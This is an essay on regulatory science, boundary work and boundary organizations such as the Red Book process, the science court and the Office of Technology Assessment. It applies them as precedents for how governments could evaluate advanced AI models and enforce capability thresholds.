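# Boundary organizations and regulatory science as precedents for technical AI governance

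## Technical experts in the service of regulation

Governments regulate many things that their own officials cannot measure. They rely on chemists and epidemiologists to set air-quality limits, on seismologists to detect nuclear tests and on statisticians to count jobs. They now need technical experts for artificial intelligence (AI) too, and most of the bodies that test AI systems for governments are only a few years old.

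Suppose a government wants to stop companies from releasing any AI model that can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. That rule is easy to write, but enforcing it takes experts who can define a well-defended network, build a copy of one, test the model on it, and judge whether a failed attack means that the model lacks the skill or that the testers used it badly. Many of these experts work for the companies that the law would restrict, and the officials who must sign an enforcement order usually cannot check the experts' work themselves.

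The United States is close to facing this problem. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three proposals in Congress in early December 2026. Each would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's version, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing any advanced model. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, had reported a similar power in a draft by Senate negotiators that September. All of these proposals would need staff who can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

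### Technical AI governance

Technical work that helps governments and others make and enforce decisions about AI, such as measurement, evaluation and verification, is called technical AI governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) gave the term its current meaning, "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI", and describes several uses for such work. It can identify a problem that needs a rule, as when researchers who track progress in video generation warn of more convincing deepfakes. It can inform a choice between rules, such as requiring developers to register their models or requiring them to disclose information. It can also increase the number of workable rules. If auditors learn to test a model reliably using only queries, a government can require outside audits without making the company give access to the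 model's inner workings.

Technical AI governance overlaps with AI safety research but has a different aim. For example, safety researchers might train a model to refuse requests for malware, and technical AI governance would provide a test that lets a regulator check whether the refusals hold. Reuel and colleagues also note that policymakers in several countries have taken up watermarking, which hides a detectable signal in AI-generated content, although it is unclear whether current methods achieve what those policymakers want.

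They warn that solving every open problem on their long list would not solve AI governance. Some of the goals conflict, because giving outsiders wide access to a model makes it harder to secure. Some of the tools could also be misused. Hardware that reveals who is training a very large model could let a government spy on people who use the same chips for ordinary purposes.

### Regulatory science

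A list of technical problems leaves open who should do the work for a government, on what terms, and why anyone else should trust the results. Regulators in other fields have faced those questions for decades. The work they depend on is regulatory science, meaning research and assessment done to support a regulatory decision, often under a deadline and with incomplete evidence. Making Science Public's *You say regulatory science, I say mandated science* (2014), a blog post on the history of the phrase, finds it in Mark Rushefsky's 1986 book on cancer policy. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, then set it against ordinary research in *The Fifth Branch* (1990). Jasanoff (1993), in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, drew the contrast along these lines:

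| | Regulatory science | Research science |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Truths relevant to policy | Original and significant truths |
| Products | Studies and data analyses, often unpublished | Published papers |
| Time-frame | Statutory timetables, political pressure | Open-ended |
| Options | Accept or reject the evidence | Accept it, reject it or wait for more |
| Accountable to | Congress, courts, the media | Professional peers |
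| Standards | Approved protocols, agency guidelines, legal tests of sufficiency | Methods that peers accept, statistical significance |

Much of the difficulty in regulatory science arises because regulators cannot wait for better evidence. A biologist with ambiguous data can repeat the experiment next year, but an agency with a statutory deadline must decide with the data it has. Taking no action is also a decision, because it leaves a product on the market.

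Regulatory science also faces harsher review than academic research. A journal's referees usually share the author's training, but a regulator must satisfy judges and legislators who do not, while interest groups have an incentive to press for readings of the data that suit them. Some disagreement over the data is in good faith. Jasanoff points out that molecular biologists, toxicologists and epidemiologists may differ over what makes an experiment adequately controlled, and regulatory studies often span such disciplines.

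Science and regulation use different standards of proof because errors have different consequences in each. Researchers in many fields report an effect only if chance alone would produce so strong a result less than 5 percent of the time. Courts and agencies apply legal tests such as the preponderance of the evidence, under which a claim need only be more likely true than false. A false alarm in a journal wastes other researchers' time, while one at an agency keeps a useful product from people who want it. If the agency misses a hazard, the product can injure them.

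Testers cannot settle the standard of proof by themselves, because it depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the harm from allowing the release of a dangerous model, and C the harm from blocking a safe one. Blocking does less expected harm than allowing release when pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + H). If releasing a dangerous model would do nine times as much harm as blocking a safe one, the government should block at any probability above 10 percent. If the two mistakes would do equal harm, it should block only above 50 percent. Testers can estimate p, but C and H depend on whose losses count and for how much, which is a political question.

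Jasanoff cites studies of how experts assess cancer risks, which found that they mixed scientific and policy judgments wherever the evidence was thin. She treats regulatory and research science as ideal types, and real work seldom fits neatly into either. Still, a test used to decide whether a company may release an AI model has nearly all the features of regulatory science.

### Boundary work

If findings and policy judgments mingle, it matters a good deal who decides which is which. Philosophers had long looked for the essential feature that separates science from everything else. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, asked how scientists draw the line in public life and what they gain from where they draw it. The term "boundary work", as it developed from this article, refers to the arguments and practices people use to mark what counts as science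 and who may speak for it.

One of Gieryn's examples concerns secrecy. In 1982 officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was using openly published American research to build weapons. That August the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering meeting in San Diego. In September a National Academy of Sciences panel, with members from science, industry and government, published a report arguing that the government should leave university research unrestricted, because it yields basic knowledge rather than instructions for building hardware and had contributed very little to Soviet gains. The panel drew a sharp line between basic and applied science to argue against controls, but blurred it elsewhere in the report to argue for support. There it said that America's technological leadership rests on open science, and noted that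 federal funding for universities had levelled off some 15 years earlier.

In Gieryn's account, science is both pure and applied, and the panel chose the description that suited each purpose. He did not accuse the panel of bad faith or argue that it was wrong about the leaks, and he left the merits of its advice to the public and its legislators. He expected boundary work wherever a profession wants to expand into a rival's territory, shut out competitors as amateurs or frauds, or protect its own autonomy. Engineers at an AI company do boundary work when they say that no outsider can competently test their model, whether or not they are right. An official also does it when describing the choice of an acceptable risk as a technical detail.

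In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, Jasanoff extends the point to government advisers. She argues that the process of giving advice creates the boundary between science and policy.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

An expert body therefore cannot prove its worth merely by keeping to science, because people dispute where science ends. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) proposes judging expert bodies by whether people use their work. It argues that technical information influences decisions only if it is sufficiently credible, salient and legitimate all at once. Information is credible if informed people judge the technical work to be sound, salient (relevant) if it answers a question that a decision-maker faces, in time to matter, and legitimate if those affected regard the process that produced it as fair.

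These are all judgments by an audience, so one group can accept a report that another rejects. A state's water officials may trust a survey by the state's best geologists while local landowners dismiss it because the geologists do not know the local ground. Most people cannot check a technical claim themselves, so they judge it by who took part and whether the organization has been right before.

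An assessment that fails to meet one criterion can be ineffective even if it does well on the others. Cash and colleagues point to the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the parties to the biodiversity treaty largely ignored because it addressed questions they had little interest in. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put great effort into peer review in its early years, but participants from developing countries began to question its assessment because so few of the scientists came from their part of the world.

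Their own case research covered water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, crop breeding at an international maize and wheat centre, and fish-stock assessment in the North Atlantic. On the Great Plains they could compare users of the same aquifer. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state managers chose the questions, federal and university scientists built the models, and local intermediaries kept the two groups talking. Several water districts in Texas had no such links. By the late 1990s their managers wanted to limit pumping but lacked the information to persuade their constituents or choose among the options.

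The evidence for the framework is weaker than its popularity suggests. It comes from a few cases in farming, fishing, water and weather, and the same researchers judged how well each system worked and explained why. They say that thresholds exist but not where they lie, which makes the theory hard to refute, because after a report is ignored, one can nearly always find a quality it lacked. Cash and several co-authors restated the argument in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), which drew on more than 30 case studies according to *Volcano alert level systems*, an article on eruption warnings. The 2003 paper claims only that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed where institutions raise all three qualities together.

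Credibility, relevance and legitimacy are hard to raise together because a gain in one can reduce another. A study that officials help to frame is more likely to answer their question, but also more likely to look political. Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues (2013), in *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*, collected such tensions from scientists and policymakers who work on biodiversity. Working faster left less time for quality control, and keeping the message clear left less room for a full account of the uncertainty. Policy work also took scientists' time away from the publications on which their careers depend. The evidence comes from only two workshops of 11 people and eight interviews, but the tensions are easy to recognize elsewhere.

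An invented case shows how they might arise in AI. A law forbids the release of any model that succeeds in more than 1 percent of attacks on a standard type of network, and a company plans to launch its new model in six weeks. The agency's testers can build and run 40 attack scenarios in that time, and the model fails at all of them. But a model with a true success rate of 7 percent would fail 40 times in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.93 to the 40th power is roughly 0.055). To rule out a rate above 1 percent with similar confidence, the testers need about 300 scenarios, which would take 45 weeks at their present pace. Even that number is enough only if the scenarios are independent and resemble real networks.

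The six-week result is relevant but weak, while the 45-week result is far more credible but comes after the model has been on sale for months. The agency could run 300 scenarios in six weeks if it borrowed the company's engineers and test systems. The results would be timely and statistically adequate, but rival firms and the public would have reason to ask why the company had helped design the test of its own model.

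The qualities can also reinforce each other. Cash and colleagues found that El Niño forecasters on the US-affiliated Pacific islands gained credibility, relevance and legitimacy when they took in data and questions from local managers. Some designers use a separate method for each quality. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security* describes a satellite-data programme whose organizers placed regional hubs inside respected local institutions for legitimacy, worked with leading scientists for credibility and let users help design the services for relevance.

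### Competing views and disputed powers

Writers on expert advice disagree about which arrangement can secure all three qualities at once. Some would separate the scientists' findings from the officials' decisions so that neither group can distort the other's work. Others would connect the two groups through boundary organizations, which are accountable to both. Sceptics expect politics to prevail under either arrangement, because governments and companies can use the findings that suit them and ignore or defund the rest.

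Much of the argument is about who holds particular powers, such as the power to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. Experts have a claim to it because estimating the probability of harm is difficult, and officials have a claim because their job is to weigh one kind of harm against another. Another is the power to appoint the experts, since whoever holds it can choose people for the answers they are likely to give.

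Who pays the experts also matters. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, the White House's task force on AI, has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Under this arrangement, each auditor's client is the company it audits. Regulators also need the power to compel data. They cannot enforce a rule about network intrusion if a company may refuse to let anyone test its model, and even a willing company must find a way to give outsiders access without exposing the model to theft. Reuel and colleagues list third-party access to models among the field's open technical problems.

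## The case for separating findings from decisions

One way to allocate these powers is to have experts establish the facts and officials choose what to do about them. The division has a basis in logic. David Hume held that no statement about what ought to be done follows from statements about what is, so every decision needs a value judgment as well as facts. In a democracy, voters can remove the officials who make that judgment, but they can't remove the experts.

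### Kantrowitz's science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted to build an institution on this division, which journalists called the science court. He first proposed it in 1967, and in 1976 a presidential task force he chaired recommended trying it. When experts disagreed in public, advocates for each side would argue the facts before a panel of scientists from other fields. The panel would report what was known and what remained uncertain, but make no policy recommendations.

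Kantrowitz (1995) argued in *The Separation of Facts and Values* that anyone who both states the facts and makes the decision will be tempted to shade the facts until the decision looks inevitable. The temptation is strongest when the audience has no first-hand knowledge. Shading the facts also hides disagreements about values between a government and its citizens. A minister who wants to keep a factory open to save jobs will find it easier to call its chemicals harmless than to say that the jobs are worth two deaths a year, but voters who hear only that the chemicals are harmless won't know they are accepting those deaths.

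Kantrowitz also worried that after a decision, the people who backed it would have a stake in the facts it rested on. If officials had to act early, he wanted them to work from an interim statement of the facts, which scientists could revise and in which they acknowledged what they did not yet know. He proposed a rule that any scientist who advised the public or officials on policy should be ready to answer questions in public from expert opponents, who can challenge claims that a minister or a journalist cannot.

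In 1993 Vice President Al Gore's review of the federal government dismissed the science court, largely because of doubts that scientific and policy issues could be separated. It recommended science advisory boards instead. Kantrowitz answered that "you can better separate facts and values if you try". He expected the boards to stray beyond matters of fact, and asked whose values their members would represent.

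### The Red Book's four steps

Regulators did adopt a version of the division that came from the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies. Congress had asked the council whether health risks should be assessed outside the agencies that regulate them. *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (Jasanoff, 1992) traces the study to worries that policy bias was affecting how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) read animal experiments. The council's 1983 report, which regulators call the Red Book, distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment estimates the harm a hazard may do to people's health. Risk management weighs that estimate against costs, politics and engineering to choose a response.

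In the chapter *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the National Academies committee divided risk assessment into four steps. A hypothetical chemical can illustrate how the steps work and where they involve policy choices.

In hazard identification, assessors try to determine whether the chemical can cause the illness. Good human evidence is rare, so they usually rely on animals. Suppose malignant tumours appear in 6 of 50 rats that receive the chemical and in 2 of 50 that do not. Chance alone would produce an excess at least that large about 13 percent of the time, so the result misses the usual 5 percent standard. If the assessor counts benign tumours as well, the figures might become 12 and 3, and chance would produce such an excess only about 1 percent of the time. Some benign tumours probably turn malignant and others probably do not. Counting them all protects health but risks condemning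 a safe chemical. The committee listed 25 judgments an assessor has to make in this step alone. A tester of AI models makes a similar judgment when deciding whether a model that completes nine of the ten stages of a network attack has succeeded.

Dose-response assessment estimates how the incidence of illness varies with the dose. Laboratories give some animals the highest dose they can tolerate and others half of it, because a small experiment would miss the effect of a small dose. But people are usually exposed to far lower doses, and regulators often worry about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The largest animal study on record as of 1983 used 24,000 animals and was designed only to find the dose that raises the incidence of tumours by 1 percent. To estimate smaller increases, the assessor has to extend a curve beyond the data.

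The shape of the curve depends on how cancer begins. In the "one-hit" model, a single molecular event can start a tumour. The probability of cancer at dose d is 1 − e^(−λd), where λ is the chemical's potency. At low doses this is approximately λd, so a tenth of the dose carries a tenth of the risk. A "multihit" model requires several events. If two are needed, the risk at low doses falls with the square of the dose, so a tenth of the dose carries only a hundredth of the risk. Both kinds of curve can fit high-dose results reasonably well. The committee cited an earlier study that used three models to estimate what dose of a nitrosamine, a type of carcinogen, would cause cancer in one rat in a million. The one-hit model gave 0.03 parts per billion, a "multistage" model gave 0.04, and the multihit model gave 2.7, 90 times the one-hit estimate.

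Exposure assessment estimates how much of the chemical people receive. Suppose the invented chemical behaves like the nitrosamine and ten million people are exposed to 0.3 parts per billion throughout their lives. If that figure is an average, some people may receive three times as much. Children may also be more susceptible than adults. The assessor has to choose whose exposure to report.

Risk characterization combines the earlier steps. If people respond as rats do, the one-hit model predicts about 100 extra cancers among the ten million, and the multihit model predicts at most about one. Under a law that allows a lifetime risk of one in a million, the chemical has ten times the allowed risk under the first model but is within the limit under the second. Assuming that people respond as rats do is also a choice, and the committee noted that different ways of converting animal doses to human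 ones can change the estimated risk by a factor of up to 35.

The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and accepted that assessors could not avoid them. It objected to assessors basing them on the stakes of a particular case, such as by using the cautious curve for a chemical the agency wants to ban and the lenient one for a chemical whose maker employs thousands of people. It warned that an assessment would lose its credibility if people even suspected this had happened.

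### Rules set in advance

The National Academies committee nevertheless recommended against moving the assessors to a separate organization. It explained that assessors need to know which controls officials are considering, so that they can estimate the exposure each would leave. Officials need to hear from the assessors how uncertain an estimate is. The committee's survey of agencies also found no clear evidence that separating the two staffs reduced political influence. But the survey was a weak test. *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, a chapter also from the National Academies, reports that most agencies had made little effort to keep the staffs apart.

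The committee wanted agencies to publish a written assessment before deciding whether to regulate, and to have independent scientists review it without the power to overrule the agency. It also wanted all agencies to follow common guidelines on what to infer when data are missing. Suppose an agency has announced that it will use the one-hit model for every suspected carcinogen unless evidence about a particular chemical justifies an exception. It cannot then switch to the multihit model for a powerful manufacturer without giving a scientific reason. Critics may still call the one-hit rule too cautious, but they will be arguing about a policy for all chemicals. The EPA writes in its history of the subject that it built the report's principles into its practice.

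If this view is right, technical bodies with a narrow mandate, published methods and no say in the decision should keep their credibility longest. People who only measure have no policy to defend, and outsiders who know the method can check whether the body treated an unwelcome result like any other. Modern examples include the body that monitors the nuclear test ban, which leaves governments to decide whether a violation occurred, and statistical agencies, which count the unemployed but do not set economic policy.

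### Questions that science cannot answer

Separating findings from decisions assumes that scientists can answer the factual questions officials give them. In *Science and Trans-Science*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) called factual questions that scientists cannot answer "trans-scientific". His main example was the effect of low-level radiation. Standard-setting bodies had accepted a yearly dose of about 170 millirems for some members of the public. If genetic damage is proportional to dose, 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Detecting that increase would take about 8 billion mice at 95 percent confidence, or 195 million at 60 percent.

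Very rare events raise a similar problem. Engineers estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by combining the failure rates of the parts, but they cannot prove that they have thought of every way a reactor can fail, and no one can run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to check the estimate. For an AI model, ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million trials, compared with 300 for a 1 percent rate.

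Weinberg also counted predictions of one person's behaviour as trans-science, along with choices of priorities within science, which depend on values. A letter to the journal that published him, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet, which research may eventually settle. Engineering can also make a question less important. Weinberg reported that new reactors emitted at most a hundredth of what the old radiation standards allowed, which brought emissions much closer to a level that all scientists would agree posed no danger.

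A science court would be of little use on a trans-scientific question, because its judges could report only that nobody knows. Weinberg thought that experiment and peer criticism settled purely scientific questions better than cross-examination did, but that adversarial hearings suited trans-scientific ones because they could force experts to admit where their knowledge ended. He considered that admission the scientist's main duty in such debates, and recognized that it was hard for experts with a position to protect. In the dispute over low-level radiation, he wrote, neither side was quite willing to call the question unresolvable.

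### Who draws the line

Weinberg trusted scientists to say where science ends, but Jasanoff (1987), in *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science*, examined disputes over carcinogens and found scientists, officials and interest groups all doing boundary work. While an agency is writing a rule, opponents take apart the scientific claims behind it, and regulators must then reconstruct a plausible scientific case. They fight over labels such as "trans-science", "risk assessment" and "risk management". The advisory panel chooses between the one-hit and multihit curves if the choice counts as science, and the head of the agency chooses if it counts as policy.

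In the late 1970s, the EPA fought over what counted as science and what counted as policy, after its advisers found fault with the science behind a proposed ozone standard. Jasanoff recounts in her 1993 article that the agency claimed the meaning of "adverse health effect" was a policy matter, which it could settle without their review. Kantrowitz's own essay can also be suspected of drawing the line between facts and values where it suits his argument. He used public warnings about global warming as an example of facts distorted by values, and many climate scientists would draw that line elsewhere.

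The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came close to holding a science court when it reviewed the sweetener aspartame. Three scientists sat as judges and heard scientific witnesses, with no lawyers asking questions. Jasanoff found that the board brought disagreements into the open but did little to guide the decision. Critics suspected its members of disciplinary and institutional bias. The board wanted more tests on whether aspartame caused brain tumours, but the FDA approved some uses without waiting for them.

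Jasanoff contrasts this with a panel that reviewed sulfites, which stop food from discolouring but can cause severe allergic reactions. Its members first recommended warning labels. After a public meeting with consumer groups, scientists and the food industry, they advised banning sulfites in some foods, including fresh produce on salad bars. The FDA agreed, and the partial ban met no serious opposition. The panel kept its credibility while giving policy advice, which is evidence against the prediction that experts do best with no say in the decision. But doctors had already reported deaths from sulfites, whereas the danger from aspartame was uncertain, so procedure may not explain why the two cases were received differently.

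Some later reformers kept parts of the scheme but gave up the strict division. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk wants to revive the science court in another form. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), she calls Kantrowitz's version fairly elitist and says that people cannot debate the science apart from its use. The National Research Council also revised its approach. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Panel Calls for Changes to EPA's Risk Assessments* (2008), a new committee wanted the process to begin by identifying the options for managing a risk, so that assessors would know which choices their work had to inform.

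### The use of an imperfect line

Defenders of separation can accept that the line between findings and decisions is blurred and still argue for drawing it. An official who hears only that the invented chemical is unsafe cannot know that this conclusion depended on the choice of curve. A better report would give both estimates, 100 cancers and about one, and explain that the agency used the higher because its policy is to err on the side of health. The official could then overrule that policy, and voters would know whom to hold responsible. The Red Book's committee claimed little more than that assessors could identify most of the places where policy enters and state their reasons.

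The philosopher Deborah Mayo (1989) argued that, even after value judgments have entered an assessment, a critic can work out what the data do and do not show about the size of the risk. Her example was the EPA's reversal on formaldehyde. According to a timeline by Putnam and Graham, the agency declined to make the chemical a priority under administrator Anne Gorsuch, then made it one under her successor, William Ruckelshaus. They also note that the interpretation of new animal data can greatly affect estimates of human risk. From the reversal alone, an outsider could not tell whether the evidence had changed or only the administration. If the agency lists its data and its inferences separately, a critic can apply the old inferences to the new data to find out which.

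This defence works only for choices that the assessors recognize as choices. The Red Book notes that a scientist may regard the decision to use the most sensitive strain of rat as informed scientific judgment, while an official sees a decision about how cautious to be. A scientist who does not notice a value judgment will not disclose it, so someone with a different outlook has to be able to point it out.

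Jasanoff thought it counterproductive to divide facts rigidly from values, but she wanted the scientists' role to remain institutionally separate from the policymakers', because scientists with political ties are less able to vouch for the evidence. The Red Book's committee had proposed almost the reverse, a clear distinction between the two kinds of reasoning without a separate organization for the scientists.

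## The case for organizations that answer to both science and government

Even if no one can fix the line between science and policy in advance, scientists and officials can work it out case by case. In *The Fifth Branch*, Jasanoff studied the scientists who advise the EPA and the FDA, and found that they kept their authority by negotiating with the agencies over where science ended. An agency and its advisers could agree on what Jasanoff called a "serviceable truth", a reading of the evidence that other scientists would accept and that was firm enough to support a decision.

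The political scientist David Guston took her work as evidence that blurring the boundary between science and politics can lead to more productive policy than deliberately separating them. But *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston 2001) also describes two dangers of a movable boundary, the politicization of science and the "scientification" of politics. Guston meant that people in one field may copy the habits of the other without thinking, not that science is free of values or politics free of reasoning. Toxicologists might decide by a party-line vote whether a chemical causes cancer, for example, or a minister might present an acceptable level of risk as the output of a formula. His remedy was the boundary organization, a body that answers to both scientists and policymakers.

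### Two masters

Guston (2000) begins his argument in *Between Politics and Science* with delegation, which he analyses using principal-agent theory from economics. A principal who cannot do a task hires an agent to do it, as a patient hires a doctor or Congress funds a laboratory. The agent usually knows far more about the task than the principal, which causes two problems. Adverse selection is the risk of choosing the wrong agent. A patient may prefer a doctor who prescribes a pleasant but useless tonic to one who prescribes an unpleasant but effective treatment. Moral hazard is the risk that the arrangement itself will reward bad behaviour, as fire insurance can give an owner a reason to burn down a building. An example in research is a scientist who uses part of a grant for a different project that seems more interesting.

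For about three decades after the Second World War, the US government handled both problems mainly by trusting scientists. In *Retiring the Social Contract for Science* (2000), an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Guston writes that this trust assumed scientists would police their own misconduct and basic research would turn into useful products without further help. Cases of misconduct and a weak economy undermined both assumptions in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Congress then began to monitor researchers and pay them for results.

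Guston (1999), in *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science*, developed his theory by examining the Office of Technology Transfer at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research agency. The office turns discoveries from the agency's own laboratories into commercial products. If an NIH biologist finds a molecule that blocks a virus, for example, lawyers at the office help to patent it and marketing specialists look for a company to license it. If the drug sells, the biologist receives some of the royalties. Congress can count the patents, licences and royalties as signs that public money is producing something. The office therefore works as an agent for both the scientists and the politicians, and Guston argued that its success in both roles kept the boundary between them stable. He suggested that similar organizations would turn up wherever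 science and politics meet.

This was a fairly easy case, because politicians and scientists both gained from every successful patent. When an agency decides whether to ban a product, one side's gain is often the other's loss. Patents are also a crude measure of what the public gets from medical research, and Guston wrote in the same essay that productivity should mean more than intellectual property.

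Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, set out three criteria for a boundary organization:

- It gives people the opportunity, and sometimes an incentive, to create and use boundary objects, which are shared items such as maps or models.
- Scientists and policymakers both take part in its work, along with professionals who often mediate between them.
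- It has a distinct line of accountability to each side.

Answering to both scientists and government is meant to keep the organization honest. If a testing body answers only to a ministry, its staff will soon learn which findings the minister likes. If it also depends on outside scientists, they can refuse to review its reports or to lend it their names when it slants a result. The ministry can cut its budget if it drifts into research that interests only the scientists. Guston compared this to James Madison's use of competing interests to restrain power. Kantrowitz had hoped to protect scientific judges by keeping them out of policy, whereas Guston expected an organization to be stable because outsiders on both sides could hold it accountable.

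That protection depends on conditions that are mostly implicit in the theory. Each side must be able to hurt the organization and must want its work enough to keep supporting it. If one side can do without the organization, or can close it alone, the other side's approval offers little protection.

### Boundary objects

Two groups can use the same thing without agreeing on its purpose. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term "boundary object" in 1989 in a study of a natural history museum at Berkeley, where zoologists depended on trappers and amateur collectors. They all handled the same specimens, but trappers wanted payment and zoologists wanted evidence about how species adapt. *Toward a general theory of boundary work* (Clark, Tomich and colleagues, 2010) quotes Star and Griesemer's definition, which requires an object to be flexible enough to suit different viewpoints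 but robust enough for everyone to recognize it as the same thing.

A patent fits this definition. It shows scientists who made a discovery first and gives politicians something to count. Lahn's *Boundary Objects* reviews examples from climate policy, including the 2 °C and 1.5 °C targets and climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Modellers can compare their models by climate sensitivity, and officials can use the same number to judge how far emissions must fall.

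A capability threshold for AI models could work the same way. Engineers might use a standard set of network attacks to compare two versions of a model, and a regulator might require a safety review of any model that succeeds in more than 1 percent of them. The engineers and the regulator would have to agree on how to run the test and count successes, but not on how much danger a 1 percent success rate poses.

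Guston also describes "standardized packages", which go further than objects by changing how people on both sides work. His example is a model agreement for joint research, which encourages government scientists and private firms to cooperate more often. But objects and packages work only while both sides accept them. If politicians stop accepting patents as a measure of productivity, patents no longer connect them to the laboratory. An AI company could likewise stop using the regulator's test, or train its models to pass it, and the threshold would then mean different things to the company and the regulator. Guston wanted an organization to maintain such agreements for this reason.

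### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress had already created a similar organization in 1972, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), to study technical questions for its committees. Six senators and six representatives sat on its governing board, with equal numbers from each party. OTA's reports described Congress's options and their likely consequences but did not recommend one.

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber explained this neutrality as a strategy for survival. A White House adviser serves one president and gains by being loyal, whereas OTA served many committees, whose leaders disagreed with one another and might lose their posts at the next election. If it had favoured one party, it would have made enemies of people who could later control its budget. Guston and colleagues drew on this explanation and described how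 OTA brought the differences between Democrats and Republicans into the office and negotiated them afresh for each study, instead of trying to stay exactly midway between the parties. Either party could then use the report for its own purposes.

Republicans won both houses of Congress in the 1994 elections, and in 1995 the new Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Guston and colleagues call the closure primarily a sacrifice to fiscal discipline, and say that OTA was by then respected and politically neutral. If they are right, OTA's design protected its credibility but did not keep it open. Neutrality may even have made it easier to cut. OTA made no recommendations. If it had, a committee chairman who won a fight with the help of one would have had a reason to defend the office.

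OTA's board gave the two parties equal seats, but a majority in Congress controlled the money and could close OTA without the minority's agreement. By contrast, the Health Effects Institute, which funds research on air pollution, began with equal contributions from the EPA and the car industry.

OTA is an imperfect test of Guston's theory because both groups it answered to were politicians. Scientists reviewed its work and could damage its reputation, but they had no seats on its governing board. Its history supports the narrower claim that experts who serve rival parties have good reason to be even-handed. It is weaker evidence that answering to both scientists and politicians would have the same effect, since those two groups want different kinds of things and do not take turns in power.

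### Conflicting demands

Serving both groups may require an organization to behave in incompatible ways. John Parker and Beatrice Crona studied a university research centre and argued in 2012 that such bodies face tensions they can never permanently resolve. The people they serve disagree about whether research should be basic or applied, and whether it should stay within one discipline or combine several. The balance of power among these people also changes over time. Parker and Crona think that managing a boundary well means knowing which role to play for which group, and when.

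*Learning from the Experiences of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2019) uses the idea of boundary organizations to examine a crisis at the panel. The panel's members are governments, and scientists write its reports. In November 2009 someone published thousands of files taken illegally from the University of East Anglia, including 13 years of emails between leading climate scientists. Critics used extracts to call global warming a hoax. Soon afterwards, readers found errors in the panel's latest assessment, including wrong figures for how fast Himalayan glaciers would melt and how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level. Independent reviews found no misconduct in the research but did find problems with how transparently scientists had collected and managed data.

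The panel's links to science and to the United Nations did not reassure the public. Outsiders wanted to inspect the process, and the panel had to explain its mistakes while defending the rest of its work. Scientists are used to arguing frankly in private before they publish a polished result, but many people who saw these arguments took them as evidence that the result was false. The panel was formally accountable to scientists and governments, which gave it no ready way to answer people who trusted neither. It did recover, and it contributed to the preparations for the 2015 Paris climate conference.

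### A loose concept with thin evidence

The panel's case also raises the question of which bodies count as boundary organizations. *Learning from the Experiences of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* points out that researchers constructed the term and apply it to some bodies that deliberately keep science and policy apart. If such bodies succeed, advocates of separation can also cite them as evidence.

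Guston's criteria are easy to meet formally. *Supporting Scientific Advice through a Boundary Organization* applies them to California's Ocean Science Trust and identifies its technical assessment reports as boundary objects, but nearly every advisory body writes reports. Jensen-Ryan (2017), in *Science-Policy Relations*, lists the EPA as a classic boundary organization. The EPA employs many scientists and listens to others, but it answers to the president, Congress and the courts. If such a regulator qualifies, it is hard to name a science-based agency that would not.

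The early cases could not show whether these organizations perform better than others. Guston and colleagues called their workshop a "plausibility probe", meaning that they were looking for organizations that fitted the idea, not yet testing whether it worked. The cases were organizations that had survived and attracted scholars' interest, so they provide little evidence of how many similar ones failed. Cvitanovic, Löf and colleagues (2018) report in *Building university-based boundary organisations that facilitate impacts on environmental policy and practice* that institutions seldom evaluate such efforts and rarely publish the results when they do.

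David Cash's comparison of water users on the High Plains aquifer was one of the workshop's better cases. He interviewed more than 80 people, surveyed 220 county agricultural agents and collected data from nine counties in Nebraska, Kansas and Texas. The results supported the theory, but the three states also have different water laws, which could explain some of the difference in how well people managed the water.

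The broadest comparison comes from a chapter that Jensen-Ryan wrote with Laura German. They began with 278 candidate studies of efforts to connect environmental science and policy, found 51 that met their criteria, and kept the 39 whose authors agreed to interviews. They looked for correlations between 47 features of these efforts and eight outcomes, including greater awareness of a problem and changes in law. Success correlated with media involvement, the scale at which a body worked, and information that was relevant, credible and legitimate. They concluded that a formal boundary organization may matter less than the process by which people bring science and policy together.

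That conclusion is a useful warning against copying an organization's structure and expecting its results, but the statistics are weak. The study had more features than cases. Testing all 47 features against all eight outcomes would take 376 comparisons, and at the usual 5 percent standard, about 19 would look significant by chance even if no feature had any effect. The people who wrote up each case also supplied missing information about it, and they may have been more inclined to call information credible and relevant if they knew policymakers had used it.

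In *On Being All Things to All People*, Parker (2014) reported that boundary institutions increase the use of knowledge and that decision-makers who deal with them have more confidence in the information they get. Parker thought active facilitation was the key to bridging divergent interests. However, officials who choose to work with such an institution may already have trusted scientists more.

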